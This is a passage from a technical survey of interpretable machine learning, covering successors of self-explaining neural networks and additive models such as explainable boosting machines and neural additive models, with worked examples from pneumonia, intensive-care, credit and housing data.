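Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, avoided learned concepts altogether. One time series Granger-causes another if the other's next value depends on its past values. Their model predicts p series at once from their last K values:

xₜ = Ψ₁(xₜ₋₁)xₜ₋₁ + … + Ψ_K(xₜ₋ₖ)xₜ₋ₖ + noise

where the last lag k is K. Each Ψ is a table of p × p weights that a neural network computes from the values at that lag. The concepts are past measurements, so their meaning is clear and there is no encoder to attack.

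Marcinkevičs and Vogt replaced the gradient penalty with a penalty on changes in the weights between consecutive time steps, and added another that pushes the weights towards zero. If the weights never change, the model is an ordinary linear regression on the past. But steady weights need not equal slopes. The earlier model that computes x² with a weight of x would incur almost no smoothing penalty on a slow-moving series, although its weight is always half the true slope. This version keeps the named concepts but no longer directly pushes the weights to act as regression coefficients.

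To decide which links are real, Marcinkevičs and Vogt train a second model on the series in reverse. This should reverse the direction of each link, so they choose the cut-off at which the two sets of links agree best. They scored the result by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true links found and the share of absent links left out. On a simulated weather-like system with 20 variables, their model scored 0.982 and a linear regression 0.838. When they made the system more nonlinear, the scores were 0.885 and 0.585.

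The model was also good at telling whether an effect was positive or negative. In simulated populations of predators and prey, its balanced accuracy was 0.932 for positive effects and 0.999 for negative ones, higher than all five rivals. It did less well on simulated brain scans, scoring 0.652 against 0.728 for the best rival. All these tests used simulated data, in which the true links are known. The number of weights could become a problem with more series, since each network outputs 400 weights for 20 series and would output a million for 1,000.

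The 2025 version for mobile networks also makes decisions over time. It is a self-explaining network that learns to allocate resources by trial and error. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* reports that an ordinary deep network earned the most reward, while the self-explaining versions earned slightly less but far more than a simple rule. A larger λ reduced the reward.

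### Concepts for ImageNet

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the original paper, recommended it for a workshop instead and thought it unclear whether the approach would work on harder tasks. The four students who later rebuilt the network reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, but this confirmed the results only on easy data. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) later tested the approach on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, as its encoder, the self-explaining network classified 58.55% of the photographs correctly.

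Sarkar and colleagues thought the network that computes the weights was too large for deep models, so they removed it. In their design, ResNet18 predicts the class as usual. A small extra layer turns its internal features into 100 concept values. A decoder rebuilds the image from these values, and a second classifier uses them to predict the class. Training penalises disagreement between the two predictions. The new design takes about 60% of the memory and training time of the original.

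Accuracy was 65.09% on ImageNet and 91.68% on CIFAR-10, where the original design reached 84.50%. However, these predictions come directly from ResNet18, not through the concepts. The classifier that uses only the concepts reached 59.73% on ImageNet (58.73% in another of the paper's tables), barely above the original design. Most of the improvement on ImageNet therefore came from letting predictions bypass the concepts used to explain them.

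The prediction from the concepts matched the model's own prediction for 99.11% of CIFAR-10 images but only 90.22% of ImageNet images. For almost one in ten ImageNet images, the concepts therefore explain a class that the model did not predict. Sarkar and colleagues' design keeps the learned concepts and the reconstruction, but it brings back the mismatch between explanation and prediction that Rudin objects to in post-hoc methods, which training reduces but does not eliminate.

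*Q-SENN*, published in 2024, also faults the early versions for low accuracy and limited applicability. It proposes a quantized successor, which restricts some of its numbers to a few fixed values. It claims that Q-SENN meets or exceeds the original aims on more complex data sets while keeping most or all of the accuracy of an uninterpretable network.

### Sufficient subsets in place of weights

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, explain predictions without concepts or weights. They object that sums of separate contributions can miss nonlinear interactions. Their networks output each prediction with a sufficient reason, a small set of inputs that, when held fixed, keeps the prediction the same even if the other inputs change. Versions of the definition differ in how much the other inputs may change.

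Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set for an ordinary neural network is NP-complete even when the other inputs all take one fixed value, and harder still when they can vary. They therefore train the network to propose a set itself. It gives every input a score between 0 and 1, and the inputs that score at least 0.5 form S. The network then processes a second copy of the input in which everything outside S has changed. The loss is

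L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card

where L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a different prediction on the second copy, and L_card penalises high scores so that S stays small. The extra pass at least doubles the cost of training.

In their main image tests, an adversarial search changed each pixel outside S by at most 0.12. The second column of numbers below gives the share of images for which the prediction stayed the same.

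| Data set | Average size of S | Prediction survived | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.42% of the image | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |

The networks produce these sets almost instantly, whereas three post-hoc methods took 2 to 4.5 minutes for each ImageNet photograph. Two of those methods were more faithful on ImageNet, at 88.94% and 90.92%, but they selected about 20% and 79% of the image. Bassan and colleagues ran the post-hoc methods on networks with ordinary training, so the results may also reflect differences in training. Their own networks were trained to resist small changes, which may help a prediction stay the same whichever pixels S contains.

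The MNIST results give some reason for this worry. The 1.42% in the table is about 11 of the 784 pixels. When Bassan and colleagues trained a network to keep its prediction with every pixel outside S set to zero, S grew to 23.69% of the image, or about 186 pixels, and accuracy fell by 1.26%. With random values outside S, about five pixels were enough in 99.11% of cases. Five pixels can hardly show the shape of a digit. Since one network learns both to choose the pixels and to classify the result, the chosen pixels might act as a code for the answer, which would be sufficient for the network without making sense to a person.

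Bassan and colleagues also trained BERT base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, to classify film reviews and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on both tasks. When random words replaced those outside S, the prediction stayed the same about 95% of the time, but S contained about half the text. They attribute its size to the difficulty of keeping the prediction unchanged when the other words are random. They also found on MNIST that S settles at half the input when ξ is close to zero, because the scores hardly move from their random starting values. Something similar may have happened with the text, in which case the choice of words would mean little.

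The largest of these tests used BERT base and ImageNet, a far smaller scale than the 8 billion parameters of Steerling-8B. The versions tested on BERT base and ImageNet still output an explanation but no longer compute the prediction from it. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe research on self-interpretable networks as fragmented, with intuitive designs for specific tasks, and the successors of the self-explaining network fit that description.

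Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, returned to a restricted structure to get a guarantee. In an additive model, each input's contribution depends only on that input, so a computer can bound how far that contribution could fall as the input varies within a given range. Suppose the contributions add up to 3, the model answers "yes" for any total of at least 0, and three inputs could lower the total by up to 4, 2 and 0.5. If the first input is fixed, the other two can lower the total by at most 2.5, so the answer must stay "yes". If the other two are fixed instead, the first could lower the total by 4, which is enough to reverse the answer.

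The smallest sufficient set always consists of the inputs whose contributions could fall the most. After sorting the inputs by this possible fall, the algorithm needs only a binary search to find how many to fix. This method does not work for the original self-explaining network, because changing one input there can alter the weights on all the others.

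## Additive models of hospital and credit risk, from boosted trees to neural networks

Like linear regression, an additive model is easy to interpret because it sums a separate contribution from each input, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Statisticians introduced these models in the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers later built the curves from decision trees and then from neural networks. The best-documented cases use hospital and credit records.

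### The formula and its link function

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced the straight lines of linear regression with smooth curves. A generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, or the probability of the outcome if it is yes-or-no, such as death. Each fⱼ is the shape function of one input, and β₀ is a constant. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

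The link function g connects the sum to the outcome. For prices, g can leave the outcome unchanged. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a sum of curves can be any number, so for probabilities g is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have log-odds of about −2.2 and 2.2. Hastie and Tibshirani add that on this scale the overall rate of a disease affects only the constant. This suits medical studies, where doctors often already know the overall risk and want to find out what changes it.

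Adding 1 to the age curve at every age and subtracting 1 from β₀ would leave every prediction the same. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that modellers usually remove this ambiguity by shifting each curve so that its average over the population is zero. A positive value then means that the input raises a person's prediction above the baseline. Centring does not determine how the model splits a shared effect between the curves of correlated inputs.

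Hastie and Tibshirani gave each curve a single input because there is too little data to estimate risk for every combination of inputs. A direct estimate of a patient's risk would average the outcomes of similar patients. But ten inputs, each divided into ten ranges, produce ten billion combinations, and almost all of them would contain no patients. A curve for age alone can use data from everyone of about the same age.

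### One patient's risk in log-odds

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, using 46 inputs to predict who would die. About one in ten died, which corresponds to a baseline of −2.197. In their model, being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever, whose other contributions cancel out, the sum is

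−2.197 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.847

and the probability of death is 1/(1 + e^0.847), or 30%.

A 40-year-old gets −0.27 for age instead, so the sum with the same fever is −1.467 and the probability is 19%. The fever contributes 1 in both cases, which multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, but it raises the older patient's risk from 14% to 30% and the younger patient's from 8% to 19%. Only the log-odds contributions can be added, so the probability has to come from the whole sum.

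### Fitting curves with smoothers and splines

Hastie and Tibshirani estimated the curves one at a time, by a procedure called backfitting. Every curve starts flat. For the first input, the procedure subtracts the constant and all the other curves from the outcomes, then fits a smooth curve to what is left, plotted against that input. It then moves to the next input and keeps cycling through them until the error stops falling. For yes-or-no outcomes, an outer loop called local scoring first converts the outcomes into approximate values on the log-odds scale.

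The procedure works with any method of drawing a smooth line. The 1986 paper fitted a short straight line around each point. In *Generalized Additive Models, Cubic Splines and Penalized Likelihood*, Hastie and Tibshirani used cubic splines, which are pieces of cubic curves joined smoothly. With splines, the procedure amounts to maximising the fit to the data minus a penalty for roughness.

One of their examples used age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes to predict whether 306 breast cancer patients survived for five years. Deviance, a measure of misfit, was 353.67 for a model with no inputs, 328.75 with straight lines and 308.22 with curves. The curves used the equivalent of about four more parameters than the lines. Three other statisticians had reached 302.30 with a formula they chose by hand after studying residual plots. It contained a cubic in age, a logarithm of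 the node count and a product of age and year. The automatic curves closely resembled the terms of that formula.

### Boosted trees that take turns

Smooth curves can miss abrupt changes. When Caruana and colleagues fitted splines to the pneumonia data, the result captured the main trends but was closer in accuracy to logistic regression than to their own model, which built its curves from decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, a paper on a Microsoft software package, named the tree-based version the explainable boosting machine. Its training procedure, which Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out in detail, runs as follows:

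1. Divide the values of each input into bins that hold about equal numbers of cases.
2. Grow a small decision tree on the first input alone. The tree splits the bins into a few groups and finds the average remaining error in each.
3. Multiply these averages by a small number, the learning rate, and add them to the input's curve.
4. Recalculate the remaining errors, then do the same for the next input.
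5. After the last input, return to the first, and continue for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Suppose that in the earlier example of flat prices, flats over 100 m² sell for $60,000 more than the model predicts. With a learning rate of 0.01, the tree for floor area raises its curve by only $600 in those bins. This leaves an error of $59,400 when the tree for bathrooms is fitted. Since large flats tend to have more bathrooms, that tree raises its curve too, and the two curves grow together over successive rounds. Ordinary boosting would use whichever input reduced the error most, and might leave the other with almost no effect on the predictions.

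*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says that this rotation reduces the effects of correlated inputs but makes training slow. The rotation divides credit more evenly among those inputs, but the even split is a convention of the algorithm. For example, if only floor area affects house prices, the model may still give some of the credit to the number of bathrooms.

Fitting one curve accurately can take millions of trees. Each tree uses a single input, and the trees for that input add up to one lookup table with a number for each bin, so people can read the table instead of the trees. To make a prediction, the model looks up one number per input and adds them. Developers usually train many copies of the model on random resamples of the data and average them, a technique called bagging. The spread between the copies gives rough error bars for the curves.

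Accuracy on yes-or-no outcomes is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *InterpretML*, by Nori and colleagues, compared the boosting machine with XGBoost, a standard package whose trees can combine inputs freely. The boosting machine had an AUC of 0.916 against XGBoost's 0.870 on 303 heart patients, 0.928 against 0.922 on the incomes of 32,561 adults, and 0.975 against 0.981 on card fraud. Every method used its default settings, which may have suited some better than others. In the 2021 paper, LightGBM, another unrestricted package, outperformed the boosting machine in more than half of the comparisons without privacy protection. The additive model is therefore close in accuracy to unrestricted trees on tables like these, and sometimes more accurate, but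 it has no general advantage.

### Asthma and the risk of pneumonia

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could help decide which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's data sets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system, which learned explicit rules, learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

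The rule reflected a real pattern in the records. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma column, but decided against using the network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but showed it as a negative weight that anyone could change.

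Two decades later, the additive model of Caruana and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.854 on the test records, or 0.857 with ten added terms for pairs of inputs. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and random forests, which average many unrestricted trees, scored 0.846. The asthma curve again showed a lower risk, as did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

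Other curves reflected how the data had been recorded. The heart-rate curve did not distinguish among rates from 40 to 120, because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered them as 0, the value for 91% of patients. If a hospital later supplied real measurements between 40 and 120, its predictions would come from a part of the curve where the model had no training data.

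### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues propose two ways to repair the asthma curve. An expert can delete it, so that it contributes zero for every patient, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because the curves are centred, deleting one does not shift predictions up or down overall. The other curves stay as they were.

Deleting the asthma term gives an asthmatic the same prediction as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. That prediction is still too low if, as Caruana and colleagues say, asthmatics have a much higher risk when they don't go to hospital. The expert has to supply the correct value for the term, because asthmatics in these records usually received intensive care. Some of the pattern may also remain in the model after the deletion, since the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease could have absorbed part of the effect of intensive care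 during training.

A corrected model would probably score worse on the old records, because asthmatics in those records died less often. The dangerous version would therefore probably score higher on a test using held-out patients from the same hospitals. In a talk, Caruana (2017) described an imaginary model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on data from a million patients, and said it was still unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

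Editing can also correct errors introduced by privacy protection. Nori and colleagues trained boosting machines with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what anyone can infer about an individual record. A strong privacy setting lowered AUC by at most 0.05 on their classification data, but the noise can put false bumps in the curves. An expert can redraw the curves without weakening the protection, because the edit uses no further patient data.

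This works only if someone looks at the right curve. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days from 3,956 inputs, had 4,456 terms, so they showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. One was a cancer patient with a predicted probability of 92.64%, whose six largest contributions all came from drugs and added up to 1.54 in log-odds. The average readmission rate of 8.91% has log-odds of −2.32, and 92.64% has log-odds of 2.53, so all the contributions together must add up to about 4.86. The six shown are exact, but more than two thirds of the total comes from terms the reader doesn't see.

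### One small network per input

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) replaced the lookup tables with neural networks. Each input goes into its own small network, which outputs one number. The model adds these numbers to a constant and applies the link function. Because each network receives only one input, a plot of its output against that input shows the shape function, however complicated the network is. A 1999 design had the same structure but used only a few hidden units per input, and a person had to inspect plots to decide when to add more.

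After each batch of examples, training adjusts all the networks at once, rather than in turn, to reduce the error in their combined prediction. The training objective also penalizes large weights and large outputs, so that an input contributes little unless the data support a larger contribution.

Two further techniques randomly switch off parts of the model during training. Dropout switches off single hidden units, which makes the curves less jagged. Feature dropout switches off whole networks, so the model must predict using the others. Agarwal and colleagues introduced it to spread credit across correlated inputs, much as rotation does for trees. However, their tuning set feature dropout to zero on all four data sets in their main comparison, so nothing in those models' training specifically encouraged correlated inputs to share credit. On COMPAS, it was set to 5%.

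After training, they centre each curve as in other additive models. They also train an ensemble of networks on different random parts of the data and average the predictions. An ensemble is still additive if it averages the networks' sums before applying the link function, because averaging the sums gives the same result as adding up the average curves. The plots show each network's curve as a thin line. The shape is uncertain where the lines spread apart, often because there are few cases there.

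### Sharp jumps and the ExU unit

Real risk curves are mostly smooth but can jump, for example at a value where doctors start a treatment. Trees produce jumps easily, and Agarwal and colleagues designed a small test of whether networks do too. They took 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They then drew 100 yes-or-no labels for each point with that probability, making 10,000 examples. To fit these examples, a network has to move sharply up or down between most neighbouring points. The probabilities follow no pattern that would carry over to new points, so the test measures only how well a network can fit the training data.

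An ordinary network with 1,024 hidden units learned a fairly smooth curve that missed most of the jumps, even after 10,000 passes through the data, and so did a network with three hidden layers. Both were large enough to represent the jagged curve, but training didn't find it. The points are about 0.02 apart, so a rise of 1 from one point to the next needs a slope of about 50. The usual hidden unit, a ReLU, outputs zero up to some value of x and then rises without limit, so a change that fits one jump disturbs the curve over a wide range. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the cause may be a known tendency of such networks to learn smooth functions.

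They note that the problem does not occur when every training step uses all the examples instead of a random batch. The failure therefore depends on the training method, but training in batches is the normal practice.

Their remedy is a hidden unit called the ExU, for "exp-centered", which computes

h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

The number b sets where the unit switches on, and e^w sets its slope. The function f is usually a ReLU capped at 1, which is zero for negative values and rises in proportion to positive ones until it reaches the cap. With w = 4 the slope is about 55, so the unit goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.018, less than the gap between neighbouring points. Two such units with slightly different values of b and opposite signs can make a narrow spike without changing the rest of the curve.

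The exponential makes steep slopes easy to reach. Raising w by only 0.69 doubles the slope, whereas an ordinary weight would have to go from 55 to 110. Ordinary units can represent any function that ExU units can, but ExU networks fitted the test data much better. The starting values were crucial too. Agarwal and colleagues drew the initial w from a distribution centred between 3 and 4, so that the network started out jagged, and found that ExU networks with standard starting values also struggled.

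A network that starts out jagged could keep jumps that the data don't support. On MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive-care records, networks with ExU units and with ordinary units both had an AUC of about 0.829, although the ExU curves had more jumps. Accuracy alone could not show which curves better reflected the patients. ExU units helped more on card fraud, where the AUC was 0.980 with them and about 0.974 without. Agarwal and colleagues' tuning selected ordinary units for house prices, credit scores and COMPAS.

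### Accuracy on hospital, credit and housing data

Agarwal and colleagues compared their model with five others, as the table shows. Better models have a higher AUC and a lower error, which is the root mean square difference between predicted and actual values.

| Model | MIMIC-II deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (error) | FICO credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
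| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

They say that AUC here means the area under the precision-recall curve, but the numbers look more like the ordinary AUC. A high precision-recall area is much harder to reach when one outcome is rare, and only 492 of the 284,807 card transactions were fraudulent. The table's scores for the boosting machine and XGBoost are also almost identical to the ordinary AUCs that *InterpretML* reports for them on the same data, 0.975 and 0.981.

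The two additive models are about equally accurate. Their differences are smaller than the variation between the five test portions of each data set, which was 0.007 or 0.008 for the two models on MIMIC-II. Both clearly improve on logistic regression there, and the neural additive model comes within 0.002 of the unrestricted network. On card fraud, even logistic regression does nearly as well as the rest, so that data set is a poor test of whether curves help.

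On house prices, the neural additive model's error of 0.562 is 14% higher than the unrestricted network's 0.492, although the model closes about 70% of the gap between linear regression and the network. A likely reason for the remaining error is that the model can't represent interactions between longitude and latitude, such as being near San Francisco. Its longitude curve jumps near 122.5° and 118.5° west, roughly the positions of San Francisco and Los Angeles. But a house far to the north of San Francisco at the same longitude gets the same contribution from longitude, and the latitude curve can't correct this for one city without also changing the predictions for every other place at that latitude.

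The FICO data contain loan applicants' credit records and their scores from a proprietary formula widely used by American lenders. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model to predict these scores, and its curves show why it predicted a high score for one applicant and a low one for another. The first had an average of 235 months of history per account and used none of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The second had 57 credit agreements and still owed 68% of the original amount on instalment loans. The predicted score rises slightly as revolving credit use increases to about 10% of the limit, then falls. The curves describe exactly how the model computes its scores, but not necessarily how FICO's formula does. Rudin made the same objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS.

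Even an exact curve is also uninformative if readers don't know what its input measures. To protect confidentiality, the suppliers of the card-fraud data replaced every column except time and amount with a mathematical mixture of the original columns. Agarwal and colleagues could plot a curve for each mixture, but nobody outside the bank can tell what the mixture represents.

Text presents a similar difficulty because it has no columns. In *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models*, Condor and Pardos (2024) had to construct 62 inputs before they could grade students' short answers about sound waves. Each input measured how closely some part of an answer matched a word or phrase from the grading guide. The additive model graded better than logistic regression and slightly worse than DeBERTa, a language model that used the text itself, though the difference from DeBERTa was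 not statistically significant.

### Several outcomes at once

Neural additive models are no more accurate than boosting machines on these tabular datasets, so the main reason to use them is what else networks can do. For example, they can do multitask learning, in which one model predicts several related outcomes together. Each input gets several small networks instead of one, and each task learns its own weights for combining their outputs. The combined result is still a single curve per input for each task, so the reader doesn't need to inspect the separate networks.

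Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six artificial tasks that depended in the same way on two inputs and in different ways on a third. They trained each model on 2,500 examples. The average squared error was 1.083 for separate models and 0.712 for the multitask model, which had the lower error in 119 of 120 comparisons. If the 5/6 they give is the standard deviation of the random noise they added, that noise accounts for about 0.69 of both figures, and the multitask model removed almost all the error that any model could. However, the tasks were ideal for sharing because they were built from the same few functions.

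The gain was much smaller on the COMPAS records. When Agarwal and colleagues treated arrests of men and of women as separate tasks, the overall AUC rose from 0.737 to 0.739. The AUC for women rose from 0.716 to 0.723, well within the variation between test portions. The curves for men and women differed more, with the seriousness of the charge counting almost twice as much for women and the effect of race following a different pattern for each sex.

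Some of these differences are estimated from very few people. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, counted 1,175 women and 31 Asian defendants among the 6,172 people in their version of the data. They also found that some additive models of similar accuracy show almost no effect of race, so the curve in any one model is weak evidence about the data.

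In the model for both sexes together, being Black raised the predicted risk relative to being white or Asian. Agarwal and colleagues suggest deleting the race curve after training, which would make the model less accurate but possibly fairer. They advise against removing race before training, because correlated inputs would then take over its effect and the bias would be harder to find. Like deleting the asthma curve, deleting the race curve removes only the effect the model attributed to that input, and other inputs may already account for part of race's effect.

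### A model of COVID-19 treatments

A neural additive model can also serve as one part of a larger network, because training can pass errors back through it. Agarwal and colleagues used data from more than 3,000 COVID-19 patients to estimate which patients benefited from which treatments. Their additive model takes a patient's details and produces the parameters of a second model, which predicts the risk of death given the treatments. This resembles a self-explaining network whose concepts are treatments, except that a reader can plot how each patient detail affects the parameters.

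The curves suggested that anticoagulants and anti-inflammatory painkillers helped less, and steroids slightly more, in patients with a higher ratio of two kinds of white blood cell, a marker of inflammation. Agarwal and colleagues consider the steroid result medically plausible because steroids strongly reduce inflammation.

A plausible curve does not establish that a drug helps. The model was trained to predict which patients died. If doctors chose treatments according to how ill patients were, the curves mix the drug's effect with the reasons for prescribing it, the same problem that made asthma look protective. A randomized trial could separate the two.

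### What the curves describe exactly

Agarwal and colleagues call the curves of their neural additive models (NAMs) "an *exact* description of how NAMs compute a prediction". Anyone with the curves, the constant and the link function can reproduce every prediction without the networks, and can see how much changing one input would change the sum.

The MIMIC-II curves describe the model exactly, but they can mislead if read as descriptions of patients. Having AIDS lowered the predicted risk of death in intensive care. Doctors told Agarwal and colleagues that this was probably correct, because AIDS is more treatable than most other conditions that bring people to intensive care. The curve compares AIDS patients with other people ill enough to be there, so it does not imply that having AIDS improves a person's health.

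The risk also dips just above systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors begin stronger treatment at those round numbers. If so, the curve can help predict which patients will survive under current practice, but it would be a poor guide to changing that practice, because a rise from 174 to 176 makes a patient safer only if it leads to stronger treatment.

A third oddity came from how the data were prepared. The risk drops sharply where the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, equals 332. Staff usually don't measure this ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop therefore reflects patients who seemed too well to need the test. Chang and colleagues also found it in boosted trees, but a spline could not follow such a narrow drop. It bent the curve between 300 and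 600 instead, and so underestimated the risk for patients who really had values in that range.

Such explanations come from people who know the hospital and can't be confirmed from the model. Some details have no explanation yet, such as a fall in risk when bilirubin, a waste product in the blood, is near 35. Caruana and colleagues warn that a bump in a curve may come from chance, correlation or interaction with other inputs, an unmeasured factor, or a real effect. Their pneumonia model showed a small jump in risk at age 67, which they thought might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They suggest retraining on another sample to see whether such a jump persists, which would help rule out chance but wouldn't show that retirement was the cause.

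## Additive models with many inputs and with interactions

An additive model with 17 inputs has 17 curves, which fit on one page. Including a term for every pair of inputs, so that the model can represent interactions, adds 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 plots. A model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. A computer has to fit these terms, and a person has to read them. Most successors of the neural additive model address the problem of fitting the terms, and some make the model harder to read.

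### Reading a pair term

A pair term is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map with one input on each axis and colour showing the contribution. A model of the California house-price data needs such a term for longitude and latitude. *Structural Neural Additive Models* (Luber, Thielmann and Säfken, 2023) gives the two coordinates a joint term, whose heat map shows which areas raise the price.

Surfaces also suit effects that build up over time. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) puts the level of an exposure on one axis and the time since it occurred on the other. Its surface for temperature and deaths in Chicago shows that heat raises the risk of death within days, while the effect of cold accumulates over one to two weeks.

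Both surfaces are readable because their axes have plain meanings and there are few surfaces to study. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues also stayed readable by using only ten of its 1,035 possible pairs of inputs.

### One network for all the curves

Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, reduced the cost of having many inputs. They reasoned that inputs in large data sets tend to be correlated, so a few shapes should be enough to build all the curves. Their model computes each curve as

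fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ_B h_B(xᵢ)

All inputs share the basis functions h₁ to h_B, and only the coefficients a are specific to each input. A single network takes in one number and outputs the values of all the basis functions, usually 100 of them. If there were just two basis functions, x and x², and inputs ran from 0 to 1, the coefficients 3 and −2 would give a curve that rises and then falls, while 1 and 1 would give one that rises ever more steeply. In the real model, training also determines the shapes of the basis functions. A reader still gets one exact curve per input and can ignore the basis functions behind it.

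A typical neural additive model has 6,402 parameters for each input. The neural basis model has 62,820 parameters in its shared network and 101 more for each input, so the two models are about the same size at ten inputs. At 1,000 inputs, the neural additive model has 6.4 million parameters and the neural basis model has about 164,000.

The largest test was Newsgroups, a collection of articles that the model sorts into 20 topics using 146,016 inputs, one for each word in the vocabulary. A neural additive model for this task would have 984 million parameters and process 23 articles per second, compared with 18 million parameters and about 9,000 articles per second for the basis model. Much of the difference in speed comes from absent words, since a typical article lacks 99.9% of the vocabulary. An absent word has the value zero, and a neural additive model must run that zero through the word's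 own network. The basis model runs zero through its shared network once and uses the result for every absent word.

Radenovic and colleagues also ran tests on three data sets with fewer inputs. One describes forest plots by 54 inputs. Another describes photographs of 1,486 bird species by 278 attributes, such as orange legs or striped wings. The third, which is proprietary, describes common objects by 2,618 attributes. The table gives the share of correct answers, except for the object data set, where it gives mean average precision, a standard score for object detection.

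| Model | Forest cover | Newsgroups | Birds | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 72.5% | 82.4% | 39.3% | 0.192 |
| Neural additive model | 73.6% | – | 41.9% | 0.206 |
| Neural basis model | 73.7% | 84.5% | 42.3% | 0.217 |
| Neural basis model with pairs | 89.1% | – | 46.8% | 0.238 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 96.9% | 84.9% | 45.8% | 0.238 |

Sharing the basis functions reduced the computation the models needed without lowering accuracy, but adding terms for pairs of inputs improved accuracy far more. On forest cover, adding terms for groups of three inputs raised accuracy again, to 96.3%, almost matching the unrestricted network. Radenovic and colleagues do not count that version as interpretable, because a term with three inputs is hard to plot.

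The version with pairs is also hard to read. For birds it has 38,503 pair terms, each with a separate weight for every species, or about 57 million weights in total. As with the hospital readmission model, a reader could study only the largest contributions to a prediction.

The model's inputs are scores for attributes such as orange legs, produced by an image network and a set of classifiers. The classifiers were trained on a different, smaller collection of bird photographs, and the larger collection has no part labels to check the scores against. The score for orange legs might also respond to the water that some birds stand in, which would be a case of concept leakage. Radenovic and colleagues' results on images therefore show that additive models can handle many attributes, but they do not test whether the scores measure the attributes they are named after.

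Shared basis functions also make the curves more consistent between training runs. Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 models of house prices from different random starting points. The average standard deviation of the curves was 0.99 for neural additive models and 0.20 for basis models. The curves differed most where data were sparse. There, the other inputs partly determine the shape of the basis model's curves, so their consistency doesn't mean that more evidence supports them.

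The design is also limited in how many inputs it can handle. Radenovic and colleagues estimate that developers would have to discard some inputs first if there were more than 10,000, or more than a million if most are zero. The version with pairs could not handle even data sets with 699 and 2,000 inputs.

### Fewer parameters per curve

Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, fix the basis functions before training. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the kind they use favours smooth ones. They approximate it by adding up 100 cosine waves:

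fᵢ(xᵢ) = √(2/100) × Σₛ wᵢₛ cos(zₛxᵢ/bᵢ + cₛ)

The frequencies z and the shifts c are set in advance, and b adjusts the waves to the scale of the input. Training chooses only the weights w, which makes the training objective convex. Training therefore cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum, and the result does not depend on a random starting point.

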